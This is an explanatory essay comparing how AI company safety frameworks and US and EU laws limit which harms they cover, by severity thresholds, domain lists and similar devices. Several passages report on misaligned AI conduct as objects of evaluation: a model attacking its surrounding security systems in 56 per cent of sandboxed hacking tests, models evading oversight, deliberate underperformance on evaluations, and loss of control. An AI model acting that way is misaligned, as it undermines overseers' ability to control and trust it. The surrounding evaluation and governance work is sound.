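# What AI risk rules leave out when they are limited by type of harm

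## What does it mean to limit a risk rule by type of harm?

Harm-type scoping means limiting a rule to harms of a certain kind, size or domain. Most rules on the risks of artificial intelligence work this way. For example, one AI model might be able to guide a person with a little scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Another might be very persuasive and lead a great many of its users to make bad decisions about their money or health. Both can do serious harm, but under the policies that most leading AI companies publish, only the weapons model forces a decision about release.

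The difference is clear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The framework names four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause serious harm. The first three each have three risk tiers, some of them provisional, and OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. Harmful manipulation has no tiers; OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers to watch for misuse after release.

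OpenAI's approach is common. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, while two, from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, list manipulation. Only Google DeepMind's policy both lists manipulation and sets conditions for halting a deployment, and the company marks its manipulation level as exploratory.

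### Frameworks, evaluations, thresholds and system cards

The policies in METR's survey are safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) publishes which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a set level. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published versions that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

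To apply a framework, a developer needs evidence from capability evaluations. These test what a model can do or help someone do, and are usually run before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes 322 questions that virologists wrote about laboratory problems in their field. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model scores only if it picks every true one and no false one. Thirty-six human experts averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI set its warning mark at 31 per cent, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78 per cent.

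OpenAI does not base its decision on one test. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests in this group, though OpenAI suspects two of them have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, the company decided to treat the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it, and they treat the result as a lower bound.

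A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes this logic as "if-then" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model gains a certain ability, the developer must take certain steps before going further. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

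Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gave an idea of how much crossing a risk threshold can disrupt a company's work. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it was also dealing with a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that the new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the restrictions that came with it. The security incident would have prompted some of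 these steps by itself. But OpenAI tied at least one step directly to the threshold, extending monitoring to all work in which the model used tools once it judged that Astra might be Critical. A score on a persuasion test could not have triggered the same process, because the Preparedness Framework has no persuasion threshold.

Developers report the outcome in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. In Astra's card, OpenAI rates the model under the framework as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The card also includes results unrelated to these ratings, from long simulated conversations that tested how the model handles mental health, self-harm and users who become emotionally dependent on it. Astra did better than its predecessor on these tests. The framework sets no threshold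 for these scores, so a bad one would not oblige OpenAI to hold the model back.

### Seven ways to narrow a rule

Drafters have seven devices for keeping a harm outside a rule, and they often use several at once.

1. A list of domains. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and only those have High and Critical thresholds.
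2. A severity threshold, which is the number of deaths or injuries, or the sum of money, that a harm must reach before the rule applies. SB 53 starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).
3. A single-incident condition, which requires that the deaths or losses come from one event. Under SB 53 sixty deaths in one attack can count, and sixty separate deaths over a year do not.
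4. A word for the effect. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons concern "lethal" systems, and it is unclear where that leaves a drone that fires an electroshock device.
5. Design-purpose wording, a definition that turns on what makers designed a weapon for and not on what it can do. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but not lasers that blind as a side effect of some other military use.
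6. An exempt user or setting. SB 53 leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on a crowd although it forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.
7. A demand that the risk be measurable. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm.

Two rules can both set a severity threshold and still cover very different ranges of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which has to satisfy the law, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, so the two financial thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Writing about Anthropic's first framework in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety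 frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) complained that numbers like these lack a clear justification, and pointed out that a developer could argue for a higher one simply to escape stricter treatment. The gap between OpenAI's thresholds suggests that this criticism still partly applies, although a company can reasonably reserve its most drastic measures for the largest disasters.

A rule can also exclude the same harm through more than one device. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100,000 people to put $20,000 each into a worthless investment. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53, but the law would probably still not apply. The losses come from 100,000 conversations rather than one incident, and bad advice is not on the statute's list of model conduct unless it amounts to something like theft by false pretences. Deleting the single-incident condition would therefore not be enough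 to cover the case. Anyone who wants to widen a rule has to find every device that excludes the harm, not only the most visible one.

The measurability requirement differs from the other six because its effect depends on the state of the science. A risk that nobody can test for today may qualify in two years. OpenAI allows for this with "research categories", which are risks for which it is still developing threat models and tests, such as a model's ability to underperform on purpose during evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the requirement limits the framework to "specific named and measurable things". That description is fair, but whether it counts against the framework depends on the alternative, because a company cannot act on a threshold if no test can show that a model has crossed it.

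OpenAI adds further conditions that overlap with the seven devices. A tracked risk must be plausible and "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce the outcome on the same scale, at the same cost or by the same people. The harm must also be either immediate or irreparable. This last condition has much the same effect as a single-incident condition, because it excludes damage that builds slowly and can still be repaired.

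### What happens to an excluded harm

The fact that one rule leaves a harm out is weak evidence about whether anyone deals with it.

Sometimes another rule covers a harm that the first one leaves out. When California enacted SB 53, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) described it as part of wider state activity, some of it aimed at companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. If a companion chatbot harms one teenager, the harm falls well below SB 53's severity threshold, but a companion chatbot statute may cover it.

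Sometimes people handle an excluded harm informally, without a threshold or legal duty that requires them to. The standard example is persuasion at OpenAI, which the company tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and removed in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

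Sometimes nobody handles a harm. This is most likely when the harm is made of pieces too small to trigger any rule. The Frontier Model Forum describes "risk creep", in which several models each add a little danger and the additions compound, though no single one crosses a threshold. Kasirzadeh had earlier made a related point about groups of models that are each below the catastrophic level but together above it. Each developer is responsible only for its own model, so nobody is responsible for the combined risk. The Forum regards the choice of baseline for measuring added danger as an open question, so developers at least know about the problem. It is difficult to prove that nobody handles a harm, since the usual evidence is that no one has published anything about it.

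A harm that a rule leaves out is a gap in the full sense only if nobody handles it. A building code is not defective for omitting food poisoning if a food inspector deals with it. Where another rule applies, somebody has a duty to act, and others can hold them to it if the rule can be enforced, which has to be checked case by case.

Harms that a company handles informally are harder to classify. The company can drop an informal practice overnight without breaking a commitment, but it can also rewrite a voluntary framework, as OpenAI did when it took persuasion out. Informal methods also arguably suit some harms better. OpenAI's view is that investigators can best catch an influence operation by watching how people use a model, and that a laboratory test before release would show much less. Informal handling does lack a point at which someone must decide whether to go ahead. That is a real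 loss, but a smaller one than having nobody look for the harm, and treating the two as the same would make narrow rules seem worse than they are.

### Two claims about narrow scope

Critics of narrow scope tend to rely on one of two claims, and the evidence each would need is quite different.

One claim is that developers and governments test for the harms a risk rule covers and neglect the rest. OpenAI, for example, commits to publishing capability evaluations for every tracked category with each major release, but makes no such commitment for persuasion. Staff time and computing power presumably go where the commitment is. Astra's system card is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because OpenAI tested for emotional reliance even though no threshold prompted it to. Scope and testing could also match because companies track only what they can measure, in which case the existence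 of good tests may determine the scope. Looking at what companies test at a single point in time cannot distinguish these explanations. It would be better to compare the same developer's testing before and after a harm enters or leaves its framework.

The other claim is that activity moves to what a rule leaves out. For example, a government that has given up one weapon builds the most similar legal one, or a company shifts its work to a product just outside a definition. This requires more than neglect. Somebody has to want the result that the rule was meant to prevent, a substitute has to be close enough to deliver it, and the substitute has to grow more than it would have without the rule. AI rules are too new to provide much evidence of this, so the best cases come from arms agreements, some of which have been applied for decades.

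Either claim could be true without the other. Testing for manipulation could decline even if no developer set out to build a more manipulative model, and a weapons maker could move to an unregulated design that governments keep testing thoroughly.

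## Which harms do AI companies' safety frameworks cover?

The largest American developers' safety frameworks cover mostly the same harms. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all cover help with chemical or biological weapons, and some form of losing control of AI systems or of the speed at which AI improves. Three of the four also cover cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus on almost the same list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

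The four frameworks differ on a few harms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, is the only one with a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a new section on loss of control, which Meta presented as widening the range of risks it evaluates.

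| Developer | Domains with a threshold | How severe the harm must be | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High: safeguards before release (for self-improvement, security controls only). Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
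| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment | "Severe", or "significant" for the lower tier; no figures | Lower tier: safeguards and internal approval before release. Upper tier: also a safety case and a recommended level of security |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "Catastrophic", with no general figure; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Planned safeguards for each threshold and an analysis in a Risk Report; a firm duty to delay only in two situations |
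| Meta, version 2 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological; loss of control | Catastrophic outcomes, which Meta defines for each domain | Decisions on how to develop and deploy the model, with a published Safety & Preparedness Report |

The triggers are not fully automatic. Staff weigh the test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and what follows can depend on competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google also treats the availability of similar, less protected models as a reason to accept a release.

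Even a commitment to "halt" leaves OpenAI some room to continue work. When Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused but continued training and evaluations that met its new security rules. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had held back, and four days later it confirmed the Critical rating. This arguably fits the wording, since OpenAI commits to halting only until it has specified adequate safeguards.

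OpenAI's row will probably change soon. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still under way in mid-August, and OpenAI later rated Astra using the 2025 definition.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability and sets a threshold for the risk it creates only if that risk meets all five of the company's criteria. OpenAI based these criteria partly on an earlier Meta framework.

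OpenAI tests for emotional dependence on a chatbot but does not track it, which makes it a useful case to check against the framework's criteria. OpenAI does not work through this case in the framework, so the answers are inferences from its wording.

1. Plausible. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. Here a lonely user might talk to a chatbot for hours a day, withdraw from other people and, in the worst case, attempt suicide. The case probably passes.
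2. Measurable. A capability test must closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI's current test for emotional reliance checks whether a model's replies break company policy on unhealthy attachment. A score on that test does not reveal how many users would come to grave harm, so the case probably fails.
3. Severe. The harm must be able to reach the severity threshold in the table, which thousands of grave injuries would meet. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 suffers a grave injury as a result of dependence. That makes 5,000 people. OpenAI's definition has no single-incident condition, so this imagined total would pass.
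4. Net new. The outcome must be out of reach of older tools, and OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example. Companion chatbots existed then, but they were much less capable and fewer people used them. The case arguably passes.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. Dependence builds over weeks or months, and a developer can retrain the model in the meantime. The case probably fails. A critic could reply that death is always irremediable, but on that reading the criterion would exclude nothing lethal, which is unlikely to be what OpenAI means.

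If OpenAI devised an excellent test for emotional dependence tomorrow, the slowness of the harm would still keep it out of the framework.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories in 2025, although nuclear weapons can cause harm as severe as any. It reasoned that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The first reason concerns how well the risk can be measured, and the second how plausible it is. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests whether they do. Google includes nuclear and radiological threats in its CBRN threshold despite the same secrecy, so the two companies presumably differ over how good a test they need before setting a threshold.

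OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. The blogger thezvi complained that the 2025 version of its framework downgraded or excluded key risk areas. The nuclear case supports part of that complaint, because the framework dropped its threshold for nuclear risks even though they had not become less dangerous.

Nuclear risk is now one of OpenAI's research categories, some of which can still affect a release. For example, if a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked domain, its safeguards must also withstand any tendency it has to undermine them. In preparing Astra for release, OpenAI treated unauthorised action by the model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm. Testers gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead.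 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, although OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Emotional dependence cannot affect a release in a similar way, because no tracked domain requires OpenAI to consider it.

### Google's lower tier

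Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has foreseen. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model will normally reach the lower tier first, so Google has to act earlier.

Google has set two of these lower levels so far. A model reaches the one for CBRN weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. A model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness if it can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's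 use of the model, and may start monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Suppose a model could help a small group kill twenty people with poison, but not attack a city. If Google had only its upper tier, the model would probably need no special treatment. With the lower tier, Google may have to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get internal approval before release. It would not have to apply a particular level of security or write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the company has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Because Google gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", outsiders can't tell which tier twenty deaths would fall into.

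Google has widened its framework in two ways. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3 as an expansion of the company's risk domains, and version 3.1 lowered the severity threshold for harms in some of them. The lower threshold does not yet apply to cyberattack or manipulation, though Google may add further levels. It also does not cover harms outside the listed domains. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, however it performs on anything else. Google leaves other harms to its wider responsibility practices.

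### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the previous version, a model that reached a specified capability needed protections strong enough to reduce its risk to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic came to see this as a collective action problem, because if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself.

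Anthropic now uses Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, for much of what thresholds used to do. In each report, the company describes the threats it considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It also has to explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report.

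Anthropic's firm promises to delay now cover only models that cross the automated research threshold, which roughly means that they could replace Anthropic's research staff or have dramatically sped up AI progress. Even then, the promises apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

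The rewrite widened the policy's scope in some ways and narrowed it in others. Earlier versions had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. An attack that killed a hundred people would exceed the severity threshold in California's SB 53, but it might not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy.

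However, the four thresholds are only the minimum a Risk Report must discuss. Anthropic has to publish its criteria for choosing threats, and it can analyse threats that have no threshold. The automated research threshold also covers fields outside AI, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, although the company currently evaluates only AI research.

Anthropic evidently takes cyber risk seriously, even though its safety framework has no cyber threshold. In June 2026 it proposed a law that would require frontier developers to test for a set of catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

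Whether reports are better than fixed thresholds depends largely on how much one trusts the company writing them. Anthropic found that specifying controls in advance for future models was too rigid, which is believable given how quickly the models have changed. But it also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company kept a fixed promise, but few have the expertise and access to judge whether a long argument about risk is sound.

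### Frameworks with a different scope

The August 2025 framework from xAI, Elon Musk's company, covers familiar harms, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it sets a different kind of threshold. The model must answer fewer than one in twenty dangerous requests. This measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas OpenAI's capability tests measure what a model could do with them largely off. A very capable model could pass xAI's test by reliably refusing such requests.

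None of the twelve companies in METR's survey is Chinese, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers large-scale persuasion as well as biological threats, cyberattack and loss of control, with yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes.

Two companies in METR's survey cover more than catastrophic harms. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on harms that could arise in its customers' ordinary work, such as insecure code and discriminatory decisions. It also covers malware and child sexual abuse material. The difference partly reflects what the companies sell. When a bank uses a model to screen job applicants, discrimination is a much more likely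 harm than helping to build a weapon.

### What companies test outside their frameworks

Developers also test for many harms that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra covers prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack a model. It also covers how Astra handles requests for help with fraud or planning violence, and whether the model applies stricter limits for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor on all of these.

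In October 2025, OpenAI introduced sets of test conversations on emotional reliance and mental health in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. A language model checks each reply for content that company policy forbids. OpenAI used the results to compare the new default version of ChatGPT with the one it replaced.

The two kinds of test usually have different consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* treats two models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and the company applies safeguards because of this. It evaluates disallowed content and mental health separately and sets no threshold for those scores, though managers could still choose to delay a release over a bad score.

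For Astra and similar models, OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, even though alignment is not one of the tracked categories in its framework. A company can therefore make a test binding without adding a category to its framework, if it decides in advance what happens when a model fails.

For the harms they leave out, Google's and Anthropic's frameworks do not give a test result that would stop a release. Google notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter safeguards than its framework requires, and Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

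## Which harms do AI laws count as catastrophic or systemic?

AI laws vary more than company frameworks in the harms they cover. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it limits to very large disasters that come from a single incident and involve certain kinds of model conduct. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition. The European Union's AI Act covers systemic risk, a much broader term that has no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

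### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the law, a risk from one of these models is catastrophic only if it meets several conditions at once. AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53* (2025), contains the full list.

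Under SB 53, the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Each threshold applies separately, so an event with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither. Property can be intangible, so stolen bank deposits should count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The law does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether psychiatric illness, for example, is included. The model must contribute materially to the harm but does not have to be the main cause.

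The harm must also arise from a single incident, another term that SB 53 leaves undefined. An earlier draft covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators halved the casualty threshold and removed "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law therefore covers smaller attacks but is less likely to cover harm that builds up through many separate acts.

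Finally, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight applies only to cyberattacks and the listed crimes, but it excludes many harms. If a terrorist built a conventional bomb with a model's help and killed 200 people, the deaths would exceed the threshold and come from one incident. The risk still would not count as catastrophic under California's definition, because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon and a human directed the attack. It would count if the terrorist had used the model's expert help to make a nerve agent.

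SB 53 also has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Information found in a textbook can qualify, but information available only from a rival's chatbot cannot. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks are more lenient on this point, since both let the company take account of what competitors have released. The second exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, but not by state or city police. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

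Some of these limits were concessions to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exemptions for public information, share value and federal activity among these concessions. Legislators also dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### What the definition controls

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer has to write about. The law does not make developers liable for catastrophic harm. Besides publishing and following a safety framework, a large frontier developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks when it releases a new model. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of models it uses internally. The policy analyst Gluck points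 out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test.

The definition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned that a chatbot was making thousands of users ill, one at a time, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

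Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the developers' duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, and not following one's own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer that followed its framework and reported on time would owe no penalty under SB 53 even if its model helped cause a disaster, although other laws might still make it liable.

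It is unclear whether the Attorney General could enforce promises about other harms. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and Google's threshold for manipulation, for example, goes beyond that. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to put its wider promises in a separate document.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so there is no similar yearly procedure for updating the harms covered.

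### New York, Illinois and the federal government

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, described in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, covered "critical harm", which required at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to Gluck, earlier wording also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's definition. The change broadened the law in two respects, by requiring fewer casualties and a weaker causal link.

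Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition virtually identical to the other two. The firm's summary lists fraud among the crimes a model might commit, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists "theft by false pretense", as California's law does. That term covers tricking people out of their money but probably not every kind of fraud.

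The three laws differ more in how states enforce them than in the harms they cover.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
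| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its framework and transparency duties, which concern catastrophic risk. Audits may make companies take those risks more seriously, but an auditor has no duty to look for other harms.

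New York has slightly more room to widen its law without a new bill. The office in charge can add reporting and publication requirements, and from 2028 its yearly report must include any changes it recommends to the law. Those recommendations could in principle include a longer list of harms.

Crowell & Moring describes a federal executive order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model within it. Each of the state laws lets officials accept a federal standard in place of the state's own incident reporting if that standard is at least roughly as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

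### The EU's four risks and its duty to look for others

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

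The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this definition into a procedure. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as one way for developers to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet its obligations under the Act by other means.

Signatories must always assess four specified risks:

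1. CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier to obtain.
2. Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

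None of the four entries on the EU list sets a casualty or monetary threshold, or requires the harm to come from a single incident. The cyber entry also covers attacks that humans direct, which California's definition mostly leaves out. But the EU list is still limited by scale. Its harmful manipulation entry covers manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it leaves out a model that helps someone deceive one pensioner.

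Signatories must then look for other systemic risks. They begin by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code gives them many examples to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, environmental harm and concentration of power. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it meets the three conditions in the Act's definition. They also consider features that make a risk more likely to count, such as how fast the harm can develop and how hard it would be to reverse.

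Emotional dependence on a chatbot probably fails OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or irreparable. Under the EU Code, speed and irreversibility count toward a risk being systemic but are not required, so a developer could identify dependence as a systemic risk to public mental health. But it could also argue that dependence is not specific to the most advanced models, since people became attached to much weaker chatbots.

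When a signatory to the Code identifies a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators need access to a version of the model with few safeguards, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. California requires none of this, although a company can promise similar steps in its framework.

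### The dispute over fundamental rights

The Code's list of risks changed several times during drafting. The first draft, in late 2024, had six. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties organisation, objected that it gave too little attention to existing, documented harms to fundamental rights and too much to theoretical safety risks. The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* reported that the third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to the optional list. Only the present four risks remained compulsory. Campaigners protested in a joint letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that assessing risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had also become voluntary.

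The drafters had two main reasons. First, the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they did not think the main risks to fundamental rights came from those capabilities. Second, they thought other EU rules could handle these harms better, including the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), and the laws on large online platforms.

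The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputed both reasons. It argued that the other laws leave gaps:

- The AI Act's rules for finished systems do not necessarily apply to a product just because it contains a powerful model. Even for high-risk products, the maker has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information.
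- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the EU designates as gatekeepers, and it requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- Whether the GDPR applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case judgement about whether the model is anonymous.

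Suppose a frontier model is biased against people who speak a certain dialect, and a company builds a recruitment tool on it. The company can test for the bias and add some safeguards, but it usually can't retrain the model. The model's developer could retrain it, but had little obligation under the third draft to look for the problem, so the organisation's argument is strong on this point.

Its reply to the other reason is less conclusive. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This suggests that greater capability can make some discrimination worse, so the drafters should not have assumed that discrimination is unrelated to high-impact capabilities. But the Act itself requires a risk to be specific to those capabilities, and drafters of a code cannot remove that requirement. Still, a recital in the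 Act, part of its explanatory introduction, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, so excluding them altogether would be hard to justify.

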